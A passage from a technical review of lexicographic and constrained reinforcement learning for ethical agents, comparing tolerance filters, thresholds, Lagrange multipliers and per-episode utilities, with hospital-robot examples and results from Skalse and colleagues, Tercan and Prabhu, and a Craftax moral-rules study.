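*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) uses slack, a permitted shortfall from the best achievable value, instead of a fixed cap. Its example is a car that can drive itself on main roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, but the trip may take up to ten seconds longer than the fastest one if that allows more self-driving. When the driver is tired, avoiding fatigue comes first. The algorithm plans with known transition probabilities instead of learning from experience. On road maps from ten American cities, it took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum.

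The planner has to divide the slack among individual actions. If every action may lose up to $\eta$, the discounted losses add up to at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. To keep the total within $\delta$, Wray and colleagues set $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a total slack of ten seconds allows a loss of only 0.1 seconds at each intersection, so the car couldn't take even a one-second detour. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax this bound in practice. Tercan and Prabhu think such slacks are generally too tight to express what users want.

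### Filtering actions one reward at a time

Skalse and colleagues generalised the 1998 algorithm, which had no tolerance, and proved that their version converges. In each state, the agent finds the highest ethical estimate and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance $\tau$. Among the remaining actions, it finds the highest individual estimate and discards those that fall short of that by more than $\tau$. It then picks at random from whatever is left. Suppose the hospital robot reaches a junction with these invented estimates:

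| Action | Ethical estimate | Individual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.002 | 2 |
| Long corridor | −0.004 | 6 |
| Short corridor | −0.030 | 9 |
| Crowded ward | −0.400 | 12 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, Wait and the long corridor pass the ethical filter, and the robot takes the long corridor because it brings more deliveries. With a tolerance of 0.05, the short corridor also passes, and the robot takes it instead. With no tolerance, only Wait passes, and the robot stands still because of a difference of 0.002 that may be only sampling error.

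The update for reward $i$ uses the same filter:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\Delta_i(s')$ is the set of actions in the next state that pass the filters of all higher-ranked rewards. For the ethical reward, this set contains every action, so the agent learns the ethical estimates exactly as if it had no other task.

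The proof needs the usual conditions for Q-learning, though a guaranteed end to every episode can replace discounting. It adds a condition on the tolerance, where $q_i$ stands for the correct action values:

$$0 < \tau < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \neq a'} \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a')\right|$$

Skalse and colleagues presumably meant the smallest gap between actions that differ on the ethical reward, since they discuss tied actions in their appendix. Taken literally, this condition excludes every environment in which the individual reward matters. If two actions tie exactly on the ethical reward, the smallest gap is zero and no tolerance satisfies the condition. If no actions tie, the ethical reward alone determines the action in every state. The proof still works if the gap is measured only between actions that differ, because once the estimates are accurate enough, tied actions lie within the tolerance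 and all others lie outside it.

A finite environment always has a smallest nonzero gap, but the designer rarely knows it, and the researchers concede that the condition is quite strong. Choosing a sufficient ethical weight raises a similar problem, since the crude bound on that weight depends on the smallest difference in ethical value. The filter does remove one unknown, because the tolerance on the ethical reward doesn't depend on how much individual reward is at stake.

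### When the tolerance is too large

Skalse and colleagues also prove a guarantee for designers who don't know the gaps. With any tolerance, the agent's eventual loss on the first reward is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

A tolerance of 0.1 therefore permits a total loss of 1 at a discount factor of 0.9, and 10 at 0.99. The loss can be this large. Suppose that at every step the robot can choose between a safe action and a careless one that causes 0.1 extra collisions on average. The ethical estimate for the careless action is calculated as if the robot will be careful afterwards, so the action falls short by only 0.1 and passes the filter. It passes again at every later step for the same reason, and the losses add up. A designer who wants to limit the total loss to 0.01 collisions at a discount factor of 0.99 needs a tolerance of 0.0001.

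The same bound holds for the second reward but not for the third or any lower reward. A looser filter on the first reward gives the agent more ways to raise the second, and the action it chooses may be arbitrarily bad on the third.

A tolerance and a weight also fail in different ways. Suppose a shortcut brings $g$ extra deliveries and causes a collision with probability $p$. With an ethical weight of 100, the robot takes the shortcut whenever $p < g/100$, so it accepts a risk of nearly one in two for 50 extra deliveries. With a tolerance of 0.01, it accepts a risk of at most one in a hundred, however many deliveries it would gain. But because the filter ignores risks within the tolerance, the robot accepts a one-in-a-hundred risk even for a hundredth of a delivery, which it would not do with the weighted sum.

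### When the individual reward never counts

A tolerance that is too small causes the opposite failure. Suppose two corridors each lead to a collision on one trip in a hundred, and one allows more deliveries. After 10,000 trips through each, the standard error of each estimated collision rate is about 0.001. With no tolerance, the robot chooses whichever corridor has the lower estimate, so it has roughly an even chance of picking the one with fewer deliveries. More data shrinks the difference between the estimates but almost never makes it exactly zero.

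A tolerance of 0.004 would correctly treat the two corridors as tied about 99.5 per cent of the time. It would also usually treat a third corridor with a collision rate of 1.3 per cent as tied, although a strict priority ranks it lower. The robot would need a million trips through each corridor to reduce the tolerance to 0.0004 with the same reliability. A workable tolerance must be larger than the errors in the estimates and smaller than the real differences, and early in training there may be no such value.

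One could start with a large tolerance and shrink it. Skalse and colleagues warn in their appendix that shrinking it to zero doesn't by itself guarantee the right policy. If the tolerance shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the agent can permanently mistake one of two tied actions for the worse one. The researchers expect a very slow decrease to work in practice and suggest linking the rate to how much the estimates are still changing, but they haven't proved that such a scheme converges.

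Sometimes the lower reward has no influence even when the estimates are perfect. If the ethical reward increases with the robot's distance from people, exact ties are rare, and a strict priority may keep the robot in the emptiest corner of the building. The algorithm has then correctly optimised a badly chosen objective. The designer could cap the ethical reward at a distance of two metres, as Gábor and colleagues capped the donkey's food, so that all routes that keep at least that distance tie.

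### An ethical weight that keeps growing

The second method by Skalse and colleagues is a policy-gradient algorithm. It represents the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters $\theta$, often a neural network, and repeatedly moves the parameters along the gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. It doesn't have to compare actions one at a time, so it needs a different way to protect the higher-priority reward.

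Let $K_e(\theta)$ and $K_0(\theta)$ be the training objectives for the ethical and individual rewards. The algorithm first raises $K_e$ until it stops improving and records the level reached, $k_e$. It then solves a constrained problem:

$$\text{maximise } K_0(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_e(\theta) \geq k_e - \tau$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the constraint. It is a penalty rate that rises while $K_e$ is below the required level and falls, though never below zero, while $K_e$ is above it. Solving the two problems one after the other can be slow, so the algorithm works on both at once, using larger steps $\beta_1$ for the ethical objective and smaller steps $\beta_2$ for the individual objective. Because $\beta_2$ becomes negligible compared with $\beta_1$ as training goes on, the ethical objective behaves as if it had already settled while the individual one is still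 changing.

When the researchers collect the terms, the whole procedure becomes one update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + (\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla K_e(\theta) + \beta_2\,\nabla K_0(\theta)$$

This is a step towards a higher weighted sum. Dividing by $\beta_2$ shows that the ethical weight at that moment is

$$w_t = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} + \lambda$$

The agent therefore still tries to increase a single number, but that number changes during training. The convergence proof requires $\beta_2/\beta_1$ to approach zero, so the relative weight of the ethical reward grows without limit. With $\beta_1 = t^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_2 = t^{-0.9}$, for example, $\beta_1/\beta_2$ is about 8 after a thousand updates and 63 after a million.

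A growing weight avoids the problem with fixed weights because it eventually becomes high enough to rank any given pair of ethically different policies correctly. In the earlier example of the robot cutting into people's space, the optimal amount of intrusion therefore shrinks towards zero during training. The agent can still learn its task at very high weights because the ethical gradient is zero, whatever the weight, once the ethical objective reaches its maximum. In practice, though, the agent has only noisy estimates of that gradient, and the weight multiplies the noise.

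The convergence theorem depends on the underlying single-reward algorithm. If that algorithm finds a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, so does the lexicographic version. Skalse and colleagues derive a local guarantee for a version based on A2C and a global one for a version based on PPO, two widely used policy-gradient algorithms. The global guarantee assumes two-layer neural networks, and the remaining error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide. With a local guarantee, the constraint may preserve a mediocre level of ethical performance even though a different policy would achieve a better one.

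### Results in three safety environments

Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic algorithms with three constrained ones, running each algorithm ten times in each environment. The lexicographic algorithms were LDQN, which filters actions using neural-network estimates, and lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO. All three had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second. Among the constrained algorithms, RCPO had to keep the expected cost below a limit, AproPO had to keep both reward and cost within set ranges, and VaR_AC had to keep the cost below a limit with at least 95 per cent probability.

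| Environment | Reward | Cost | Cost limit for the constrained algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Raising a pole on a moving cart | Leaving a safe region | 10 |
| GridNav | Reaching a goal quickly | Entering unsafe squares | 5 |
| Intersection | 10 for driving through dense traffic to a destination | 1 per collision | 1 |

In CartSafe, all the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as algorithms with no safety objective. The lexicographic A2C and PPO were more cautious and earned less. But LDQN sometimes left the safe region, and the researchers note that a policy can earn high reward in this environment without ever leaving it. LDQN therefore missed the lexicographic optimum, even though its results were among the best. Varying its tolerance from 0 to 1 changed its performance only gradually.

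In GridNav, LDQN was the safest algorithm but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. The lexicographic A2C and PPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC. Errors in LDQN's cost estimates may have hidden ties between actions, which would have let it choose by reward. Its tolerance for ties was 5 per cent of the best estimated value, which is close to zero when the best achievable cost is close to zero. But the environment moves the agent in a random direction on one step in ten, so travelling near unsafe squares is risky, and a strict priority on safety may require staying at the start.

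In Intersection, every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, yet still increased its reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve the first objective at least improves the second. This is a poor outcome when the first objective is a moral priority, because a car that can't learn to avoid collisions still learns to reach its destination. The constraint protects only the safety level that training has reached, so it can't prevent this.

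The comparison slightly favours the lexicographic algorithms on safety, because the constrained ones were designed to keep the cost within set limits, not to minimise it. A separate test varied the number of rewards in random environments with 256 or 512 states. Training time grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards, so a long list of ranked rewards need not be much harder to learn than a short one.

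### Thresholds and the missed goal

Tercan and Prabhu study a related order in which every objective except the last has a threshold, and any value above the threshold counts as equal to it. This suits aims such as arriving within thirty minutes, where arriving earlier has no further benefit. Earlier researchers adapted Q-learning to such thresholds, but the adaptation lacks the usual convergence guarantee because the Bellman equation no longer holds.

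With a plain sum of rewards, the agent can ignore what it has already collected, but with a threshold the past matters. A donkey that needs ten units of food and has eaten ten should guard the plates, while one that has eaten two should keep eating, even if both stand in the same place. The state must therefore record how much the donkey has eaten to determine the right action. Gábor and colleagues applied their cap at every step to get a usable recursion, and acknowledged that this approximation could miss the best solutions.

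The missing record can be a serious problem for a moral objective. Suppose the hospital robot may cause at most one collision per shift. An agent that applies this threshold to its estimates of future collisions allows one more collision at every step, even after it has caused one. A 2011 study by Peter Vamplew and co-authors showed that thresholded Q-learning fails on objectives that give rewards before the end of an episode, as collisions do.

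Tercan and Prabhu found a second kind of failure, which they demonstrate with a small maze. The goal is two squares above the start, with a penalty square between them. The agent's first objective is to reach the goal, and its second is to avoid the penalty. It can go straight to the goal in two moves or take a four-move detour that avoids the penalty. A designer who doesn't mind how long the agent takes to reach the goal would want the detour.

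With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the first move of the direct route is worth 0.9 and the first move of the detour is worth 0.729. A tolerance must therefore be at least 0.171 to permit the detour. On the last square before the goal, stepping into the goal is worth 1. Bumping into the outer wall is worth 0.9, because the agent assumes it will step into the goal afterwards. A tolerance of 0.171 permits that move too, and since neither move brings a penalty, they tie on the second objective. An agent that always breaks the tie in favour of the wall never reaches the goal.

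Preventing this requires a tolerance below 0.1, so no tolerance works for the whole maze. Tercan and Prabhu show that the two requirements are compatible only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose values close to 1. A fixed threshold doesn't help either. At a threshold of 1, only the final step into the goal is good enough, so the agent ignores the penalty and takes the direct route. At 0.729, both the detour and bumping into the wall meet the threshold.

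In a longer maze, the agent passes two rows with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra moves. A sensible policy might avoid only the heavier penalties. But because of discounting, the same detour lowers the value of the first objective more when it is closer to the goal. At a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is 0.171 for a detour around the last row and 0.139 for one around the row before it. Any tolerance large enough for the agent to avoid the heavy penalty in the last row therefore also lets it avoid the lighter one before it.

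The researchers also tried basing the estimates on what the agent actually does next, so that the estimates wouldn't depend on the agent behaving perfectly later, but the policy oscillated. The convergence proof for that update requires the agent to eventually choose the highest-value action, which an agent with thresholds often doesn't do.

None of this contradicts the convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which requires a tolerance below every real gap. Tercan and Prabhu note that very small tolerances avoid these problems by limiting the method to a strict order. In the first maze, an agent following a strict order would go straight through the penalty, because discounting makes a later arrival worse on the first objective.

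### Turning the gradient away from harm

Tercan and Prabhu instead propose a policy-gradient method that doesn't need the Bellman equation for a thresholded objective. At each update, the method finds the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold and computes that objective's gradient, $g$. If a step along $g$ would lower a higher-ranked objective with gradient $a$, the method turns the step towards $a$. If no direction is acceptable for all the higher-ranked objectives, it stops.

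A step at a right angle to $a$ leaves the higher objective unchanged only if the step is infinitely small. Real steps are longer, and on a curved surface they can lower it. The algorithm therefore keeps the step within an angle of $90^\circ - \Delta$ from $a$, where $\Delta$ is a safety margin that the designer chooses. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients, the corrected step points in the direction

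$$g + a\,\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}\left(\sin\varphi\tan\Delta - \cos\varphi\right)$$

This is again a weighted sum of the two gradients. If they are equally long and 120 degrees apart, the weight on the higher objective is 0.5 with no margin and about 0.65 with a margin of 10 degrees. The algorithm recalculates the weight at every step and sets it to zero when the original step is acceptable. By contrast, the ethical weight in Skalse and colleagues' method grows throughout training, whether or not the objectives conflict.

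Tercan and Prabhu prove that small enough steps never lower the higher-ranked objectives if all the objectives are smooth and concave (curved like a dome). The expected reward of a neural-network policy generally isn't concave, so the evidence for reinforcement learning has to come from experiments. In a maze where the first objective was to limit penalties along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes. When the first objective was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 did. These results are modest and the mazes were small, but thresholded Q-learning failed in both settings.

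The last test was a binary tree with five levels of left-or-right choices and a fruit at the end of each path. Each fruit had six nutrient values, and the agent had to find the one that matched a ranked list of requirements. The projection method could find it with a suitable safety margin, while thresholded Q-learning and projection without a margin both failed. The results are averages over three runs, and success depended strongly on the margin. The designer therefore no longer has to choose an ethical weight, but still has to tune the margin. *LPPG-RL*, the 2025 algorithm for strictly prioritised objectives, also projects policy gradients in order of priority.

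## Moral limits kept on average and in every episode

Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient method raises the ethical objective as far as it can and then uses a Lagrange multiplier to hold it there. A constrained MDP relies on the same device, but the designer chooses the level in advance. If $C$ is the number of violations in an episode and $d$ is the limit, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_0^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \leq d$$

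As Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, most methods for safe reinforcement learning take this form.

### A weight that training adjusts

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn it back into a single number, the Lagrangian:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\;\; V_0^{\pi} - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - d\right)$$

For any given multiplier $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. The agent therefore maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ for each expected violation, which is a weighted sum with $\lambda$ as the ethical weight. Unlike a fixed weight, $\lambda$ changes during training. After a batch of episodes with $\hat{C}$ violations on average, the algorithm sets

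$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of breaking the constraint.

Suppose the hospital allows half a collision per shift on average. While $\lambda$ is below 1.67, Reckless is the best policy, and its four collisions a shift push $\lambda$ up quickly. From 1.67 to 3, Brisk is best, and its one collision a shift still pushes $\lambda$ up. Above 3, Careful is best, and $\lambda$ falls until the robot switches back to Brisk. Over many shifts the robot averages 7.5 deliveries and half a collision, which is the best result the limit allows. It achieves this only by alternating between Brisk and Careful, so a designer who stops training gets either Careful, which leaves the allowance unused, or Brisk, which breaks the limit.

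The textbook warns that this kind of training can oscillate, and mentions corrections that make the swings smaller. These corrections can't remove the cause, which is that Careful, Brisk and all mixtures of the two have the same score at $\lambda = 3$, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine which mixture the robot should use.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the problem arises even with three states. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places, and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task, but no fixed weights ensure that the agent learns a solution, and adjusting the weights doesn't lead to one either. They therefore make the multipliers part of the state and keep updating them after training.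 The agent learns how to act for every value of the multipliers, and the updates switch it between these behaviours as it runs. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one.

This works better for a requirement to patrol two regions than for a ban on harm. Under the same scheme, a hospital robot that has just hit somebody drives carefully for a while because the collision raised $\lambda$. Each shift without a collision lowers $\lambda$ again, until the penalty for another collision is smaller than the reward the robot gains by allowing one.

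### How a limit differs from a priority

A constrained agent goes all the way up to the limit when doing so earns more reward. With a limit of 1.5 collisions per shift, the best robot follows Brisk five times in six and Reckless otherwise, averaging 9.83 deliveries and exactly 1.5 collisions per shift. With a limit of 4 or more, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the robot always follows Reckless.

The final value of $\lambda$ is the number of deliveries the robot could gain from one more collision at that point. It is 3 when the limit is half a collision and about 1.67 when the limit is 1.5. It depends on the layout of the hospital and the strictness of the limit, though it is easy to misread as a judgement about how bad a collision is.

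The designer also has to know what level of harm is achievable. *MoralityGym*, a set of 98 test environments by Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), includes a version of the trolley problem. A robot can do nothing while a trolley kills five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push a bystander in front of it so that only the bystander dies. No choice satisfies a limit of zero deaths. A limit of three allows both diverting and pushing, and the robot chooses between them according to its own task. To get as few deaths as possible, the designer would have to know in advance that the minimum is one.

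Skalse and Abate's definition of a threshold objective closes part of this gap. It ranks policies that miss the threshold by their moral reward and those that meet it by their task reward. The multiplier $\lambda$ has a similar effect. If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ grows without bound, and the agent puts ever more weight on reducing harm.

When the limit is zero, $\lambda$ can never fall, because $\hat{C} - 0$ is never negative. In the hospital, $\lambda$ climbs until it passes 3, the robot switches to Careful, and $\lambda$ stops. The algorithm has then found a sufficient ethical weight by trial and error, without computing the convex hull. In practice, the robot's random exploratory moves still cause occasional collisions, and each one raises $\lambda$ further, so training can end with the problems of a very large weight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover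 this case either, because it assumes that some policy does better than every requirement by a margin, and no policy can have fewer than zero collisions.

### Averaging before or after the utility

Brisk and Erratic both average one collision per shift, so they have the same effect on $\lambda$, although Erratic causes all of its collisions in one shift out of ten. The utility of the average, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, is the same for both, but the average of the utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$, can differ.

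Two robots, Even and Uneven, each work two shifts and make nine deliveries per shift. Even causes one collision in each shift, while Uneven causes none in one shift and two in the other. Both average nine deliveries and one collision per shift.

| Utility of a shift | Utility of the average (both robots) | Average of the utility, Even | Average of the utility, Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries minus 5 per collision | 4 | 4 | 4 |
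| Deliveries if at most one collision, otherwise 0 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Deliveries if no collision, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

The weighted sum gives the same result whether the designer averages over shifts before or after applying it. Uneven scores 9 in its clean shift and −1 in the other, so its average is 4, the same as Even's. The order does matter for the non-linear utilities. For example, a rule that allows one collision per shift favours Even when the designer applies it to each shift separately.

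The last row shows that judging each episode separately doesn't always favour the robot that spreads harm out. Under a rule that forbids any collision, Uneven has one good shift and Even has none, so Uneven ranks higher, although both robots hit two people. The rule also gives a robot no reason to avoid further collisions after the first one in a shift.

The length of an episode is the designer's choice too. If a rule allows one collision per eight-hour shift, switching to four-hour shifts doubles the number allowed per day. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that some harms have no single right period over which to measure them. Their example is a company whose workers handle toxic substances. A large dose can injure a worker within a day, moderate doses can add up over a month, and small ones over years. The damage at each scale is a non-linear function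 of the dose, so a rota that is safe at one timescale may be unsafe at another. Current methods usually apply the utility at only one: to the average over many episodes, to each episode's total, or to the rewards $\mathbf{r}_t$ at each step, which gives $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t u(\mathbf{r}_t)\right]$.

### When the average is enough

An absolute prohibition that is kept on average is also kept in every episode, because an average of zero violations means zero in each one, as with the civic policy in the civility game.

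A policy that keeps a prohibition almost exactly is nearly as good. Markov's inequality, a basic result of probability theory, limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large:

$$P(C \geq k) \leq \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}$$

If a robot averages 0.01 collisions per shift, Markov's inequality implies that at most one shift in a hundred contains a collision. The protection is much weaker when the permitted average is high. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. The inequality permits no larger share of such episodes when the average is 10.

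A designer can also use the inequality to choose the average limit. A limit of 0.02 collisions per shift is enough to keep shifts with two or more collisions below 1 per cent of all shifts. This limit is very strict, since it rules out a robot that causes exactly one collision in every twentieth shift and never causes two in the same shift.

### Keeping a running total

A robot with a limit on each episode has to keep track of how much of that limit is left, just as the hungry donkey had to keep track of how much it had eaten. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that non-linear utilities in general have this difficulty, because their returns do not add up as the Bellman equation requires.

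The standard solution is to add the running total to the state. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, replace each state $s$ with a pair $(s, c)$, where $c$ is the cost so far. The agent pays no penalty while the total stays within the limit. On the step that takes it over, it pays $\lambda$ times everything it has accumulated, and it pays $\lambda$ for each further unit after that. An episode with total cost $D$ then scores

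$$R \;\text{ if } D \leq c_{\max}, \qquad R - \lambda D \;\text{ if } D > c_{\max}$$

where $R$ is the discounted task reward and $c_{\max}$ is the limit. They divide each penalty by the discount at that step, so that a late violation counts as much as an early one. This avoids the problem of delayed harm that a fixed ethical weight has under discounting.

They prove that an infinite $\lambda$ keeps every episode within the limit. For designers who accept a small probability $\alpha$ of exceeding it, a finite value is enough:

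$$\lambda \geq \frac{\Psi^* - \bar{\Psi}}{\alpha\, c_{\max}}$$

Here $\Psi^*$ is the best task value without any limit, and $\bar{\Psi}$ is the best value that respects the limit in every episode. In the hospital, Reckless makes 14 deliveries, and Brisk makes 9 without ever causing more than one collision in a shift. Setting $\lambda = (14-9)/0.01 = 500$ is therefore enough to keep breaches below one shift in a hundred.

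If the environment is finite and episodes have a fixed maximum length, the extended environment is also finite, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' theorem applies to it. Some finite penalty is then enough to keep every episode within the limit, as long as at least one policy can do so. There may be no such policy if people can step in front of the robot at any moment. The extended environment is also larger than the original. With 10,000 original states and totals from 0 to 20, a table needs 210,000 rows.

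Other methods track how much of the allowance is left instead of how much the agent has used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) do this in *Sauté RL*, which aims to keep a limit "almost surely", meaning with probability one, and works with any standard learning algorithm. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a separate computation to find the states from which the agent can finish safely with its remaining allowance. The agent then discards actions that lead out of those states, so the method needs no multiplier.

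### Three moral rules in Craftax

In an August 2026 preprint, Singh and colleagues tested whether training an agent to keep limits in every episode produces different conduct from training it to keep them on average. They used Craftax, a fast survival game in which an agent gathers resources, develops tools and deals with creatures in levels that are newly generated each time. They added three rules, each forbidding something that can earn points.

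| Dilemma | Violation | Agent without ethical training |
|---|---|---|
| No Killing | Killing a cow, bat or snail (growing plants is an alternative source of food) | Kills in 95% of episodes |
| Sustainability | Each unit of wood beyond eight in an episode | Takes about five units too many |
| Proportional Force | Killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away | 1.4 violations per 100,000 steps |

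The study compared four training methods. The first subtracts 10 points from the game score for each violation, and some versions also end the episode after the first or fourth violation. The second uses a weighted sum with five ethical weights from 0.1 to 10. The third, the Lagrangian method, uses average limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations per episode. The fourth maximises the average of a utility applied to each episode's totals. Including control experiments, there were 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds for every setting.

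All agents had the same network and learning settings and took the same test, in which a detector counted violations without punishing them. The detector matters because the game records only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so its records are the same whether an agent kills one cow or five. Each experimental setting produced about 2,400 test episodes.

The per-episode utility works like a gate. For an episode with game score $R$, $v$ violations and an allowance of $k$, it is

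$$u(R, v) = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - \rho\, v$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the factor 12 makes the rise steep, so the gate is almost fully open at $k$ violations and almost closed at $k+1$. The penalty $\rho$ applies to every violation, whether the gate is open or closed. It is 1 in the versions with an allowance and 10 in the strict version, which allows none. For an allowance of one kill and a score of 34, the utility is 34 with no kills, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two.

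### Paying out the utility step by step

A utility of the whole episode isn't yet a reward that a standard algorithm can use. Singh and colleagues convert it by paying the agent, at each step, the change in utility since the step before:

$$r_t^u = u(\text{totals after step } t) - u(\text{totals before step } t)$$

When these payments are added up, the intermediate values cancel and only the final utility remains. In an invented example, an episode has an allowance of one kill, and each kill brings 2.5 points, roughly what Singh and colleagues estimate for No Killing.

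| Event | Score so far | Kills so far | Utility so far | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers resources worth 10 | 10 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Kills a cow | 12.5 | 1 | 11.47 | 1.47 |
| Gathers resources worth 5 | 17.5 | 1 | 16.46 | 4.99 |
| Kills another cow | 20 | 2 | −1.95 | −18.41 |
| Gathers resources worth 5 | 25 | 2 | −1.94 | 0.01 |

The rewards add up to −1.94, the utility of the whole episode. The same act brings a reward of 1.47 the first time and −18.41 the second, so the agent can't predict its reward from its surroundings alone. Singh and colleagues therefore add the running totals of score and penalties to its observations. This makes the problem an ordinary one with a single reward again, and they train the agent with PPO.

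The reward terms cancel exactly only without discounting. Most runs used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes later terms count for less, so the agent's target differs somewhat from the intended utility. Singh and colleagues measured the effect by repeating some runs with a factor of 1. They report a bias of up to 3 or 4 points, which lowered the score on No Killing by about 3 points and raised the score on Sustainability.

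The gate doesn't create a strict priority either. Singh and colleagues write that other episodes cannot compensate for a violating one. This is right in the sense that a clean episode doesn't allow extra kills in another, as it would under an average limit. But the agent still maximises average utility. Exceeding the allowance in one episode out of a hundred lowers that average by about 0.35 points, so the agent would accept that risk if the riskier way of playing earned half a point more in all the other episodes.

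### Similar averages, different worst episodes

The four methods performed alike on average score and average violations. The agent without ethical training scored 37.1. Agents that almost never broke the rule on No Killing scored between 30.9 and 31.9, about 16 per cent less, whichever method had trained them. Singh and colleagues expected this result. Both averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a well-tuned weighted sum finds the best combinations of the two. They argue that if another method had done better on both, the weighted sums would probably have been poorly tuned.

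The methods differed in how they distributed violations between episodes. For No Killing, Singh and colleagues compared three agents with similar scores:

| Agent | Mean score | Kills per 1,000 steps | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes | Episodes with more than one kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, allowance of 1 | 34.2 | 1.7 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
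| Weighted sum, ethical weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

The agent trained on the per-episode utility killed slightly more often than the Lagrangian agent but almost never twice in one episode. It used its allowance, as expected when a kill earns about 2.5 points and carries a penalty of 1.

Its advantage over the Lagrangian agent is statistically significant but small, with about 10 of roughly 2,400 episodes over the allowance instead of 31. The Lagrangian agent's only target was an average of half a kill per episode, and it was not told to stay at or below one kill in each. By Markov's inequality, that average could have allowed two or more kills in up to a quarter of episodes. Under this rule, in this game, limiting the average happened to control individual episodes quite well.

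The gap to the weighted sum is much larger, but part of it comes from the choice of weights. With a penalty of 10 and a weight of 0.1, each kill subtracts 1 point, less than it typically adds, so this agent killed nearly twice as often as the other two. The next weight in the series, 0.3, triples the deduction. Another weighted-sum agent scored 32.9 and averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth. Linear interpolation between the two weighted-sum agents gives about 1.7 kills at a score of 34.2, still well above 1.04. A finer series of weights would have made the comparison fairer.

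To test whether the running totals alone explain the result, Singh and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they showed the same totals to agents trained on a weighted sum. At a score of 32.5, the worst tenth averaged 1.12 kills, close to the 1.18 of the weighted-sum agent that couldn't see the totals. The totals therefore made little difference, which fits the theory, since past violations don't affect the best next action under a weighted sum. But the control scored nearly two points less than the per-episode agent, so the two were never compared at the same score.

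Raising the allowance from one kill to two and then four increased the average number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10, while the score fell from 34.15 to 34.00 and 33.24. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the temptation is in the first kill. They may be right, but a larger allowance permits everything a smaller one does, so an agent that fully optimised its utility would not have done worse. Imperfect training, discounting or chance must explain at least part of the decline in score.

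On Sustainability the gap was wider. At a score of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. The per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent in 55 per cent. The per-episode agent's two figures are consistent only if its three runs differed widely, because if a tenth of a run's episodes have at least two violations, the worst tenth must average at least two. One Sustainability seed did collapse. The test was also easier, because an extra unit of wood brought only about 1.1 points and cost 1, so the agent had little reason to use its allowance. Judged by averages, one heavily weighted sum did better than the other methods in this region.

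Proportional Force revealed a different weakness. Singh and colleagues wrote one utility by hand and learned another by fitting a neural network to pairs of episodes, which they had labelled with their own rule. The network learned that an episode with no violations is better than an episode with one, but the data had no episodes with two or three violations for it to learn from. At a score of 40, it rated an episode with three violations at −21.9 and an episode with one at −26.2, so the worse episode ranked higher. Agents trained on the learned utility lost about 1.5 points without becoming safer.

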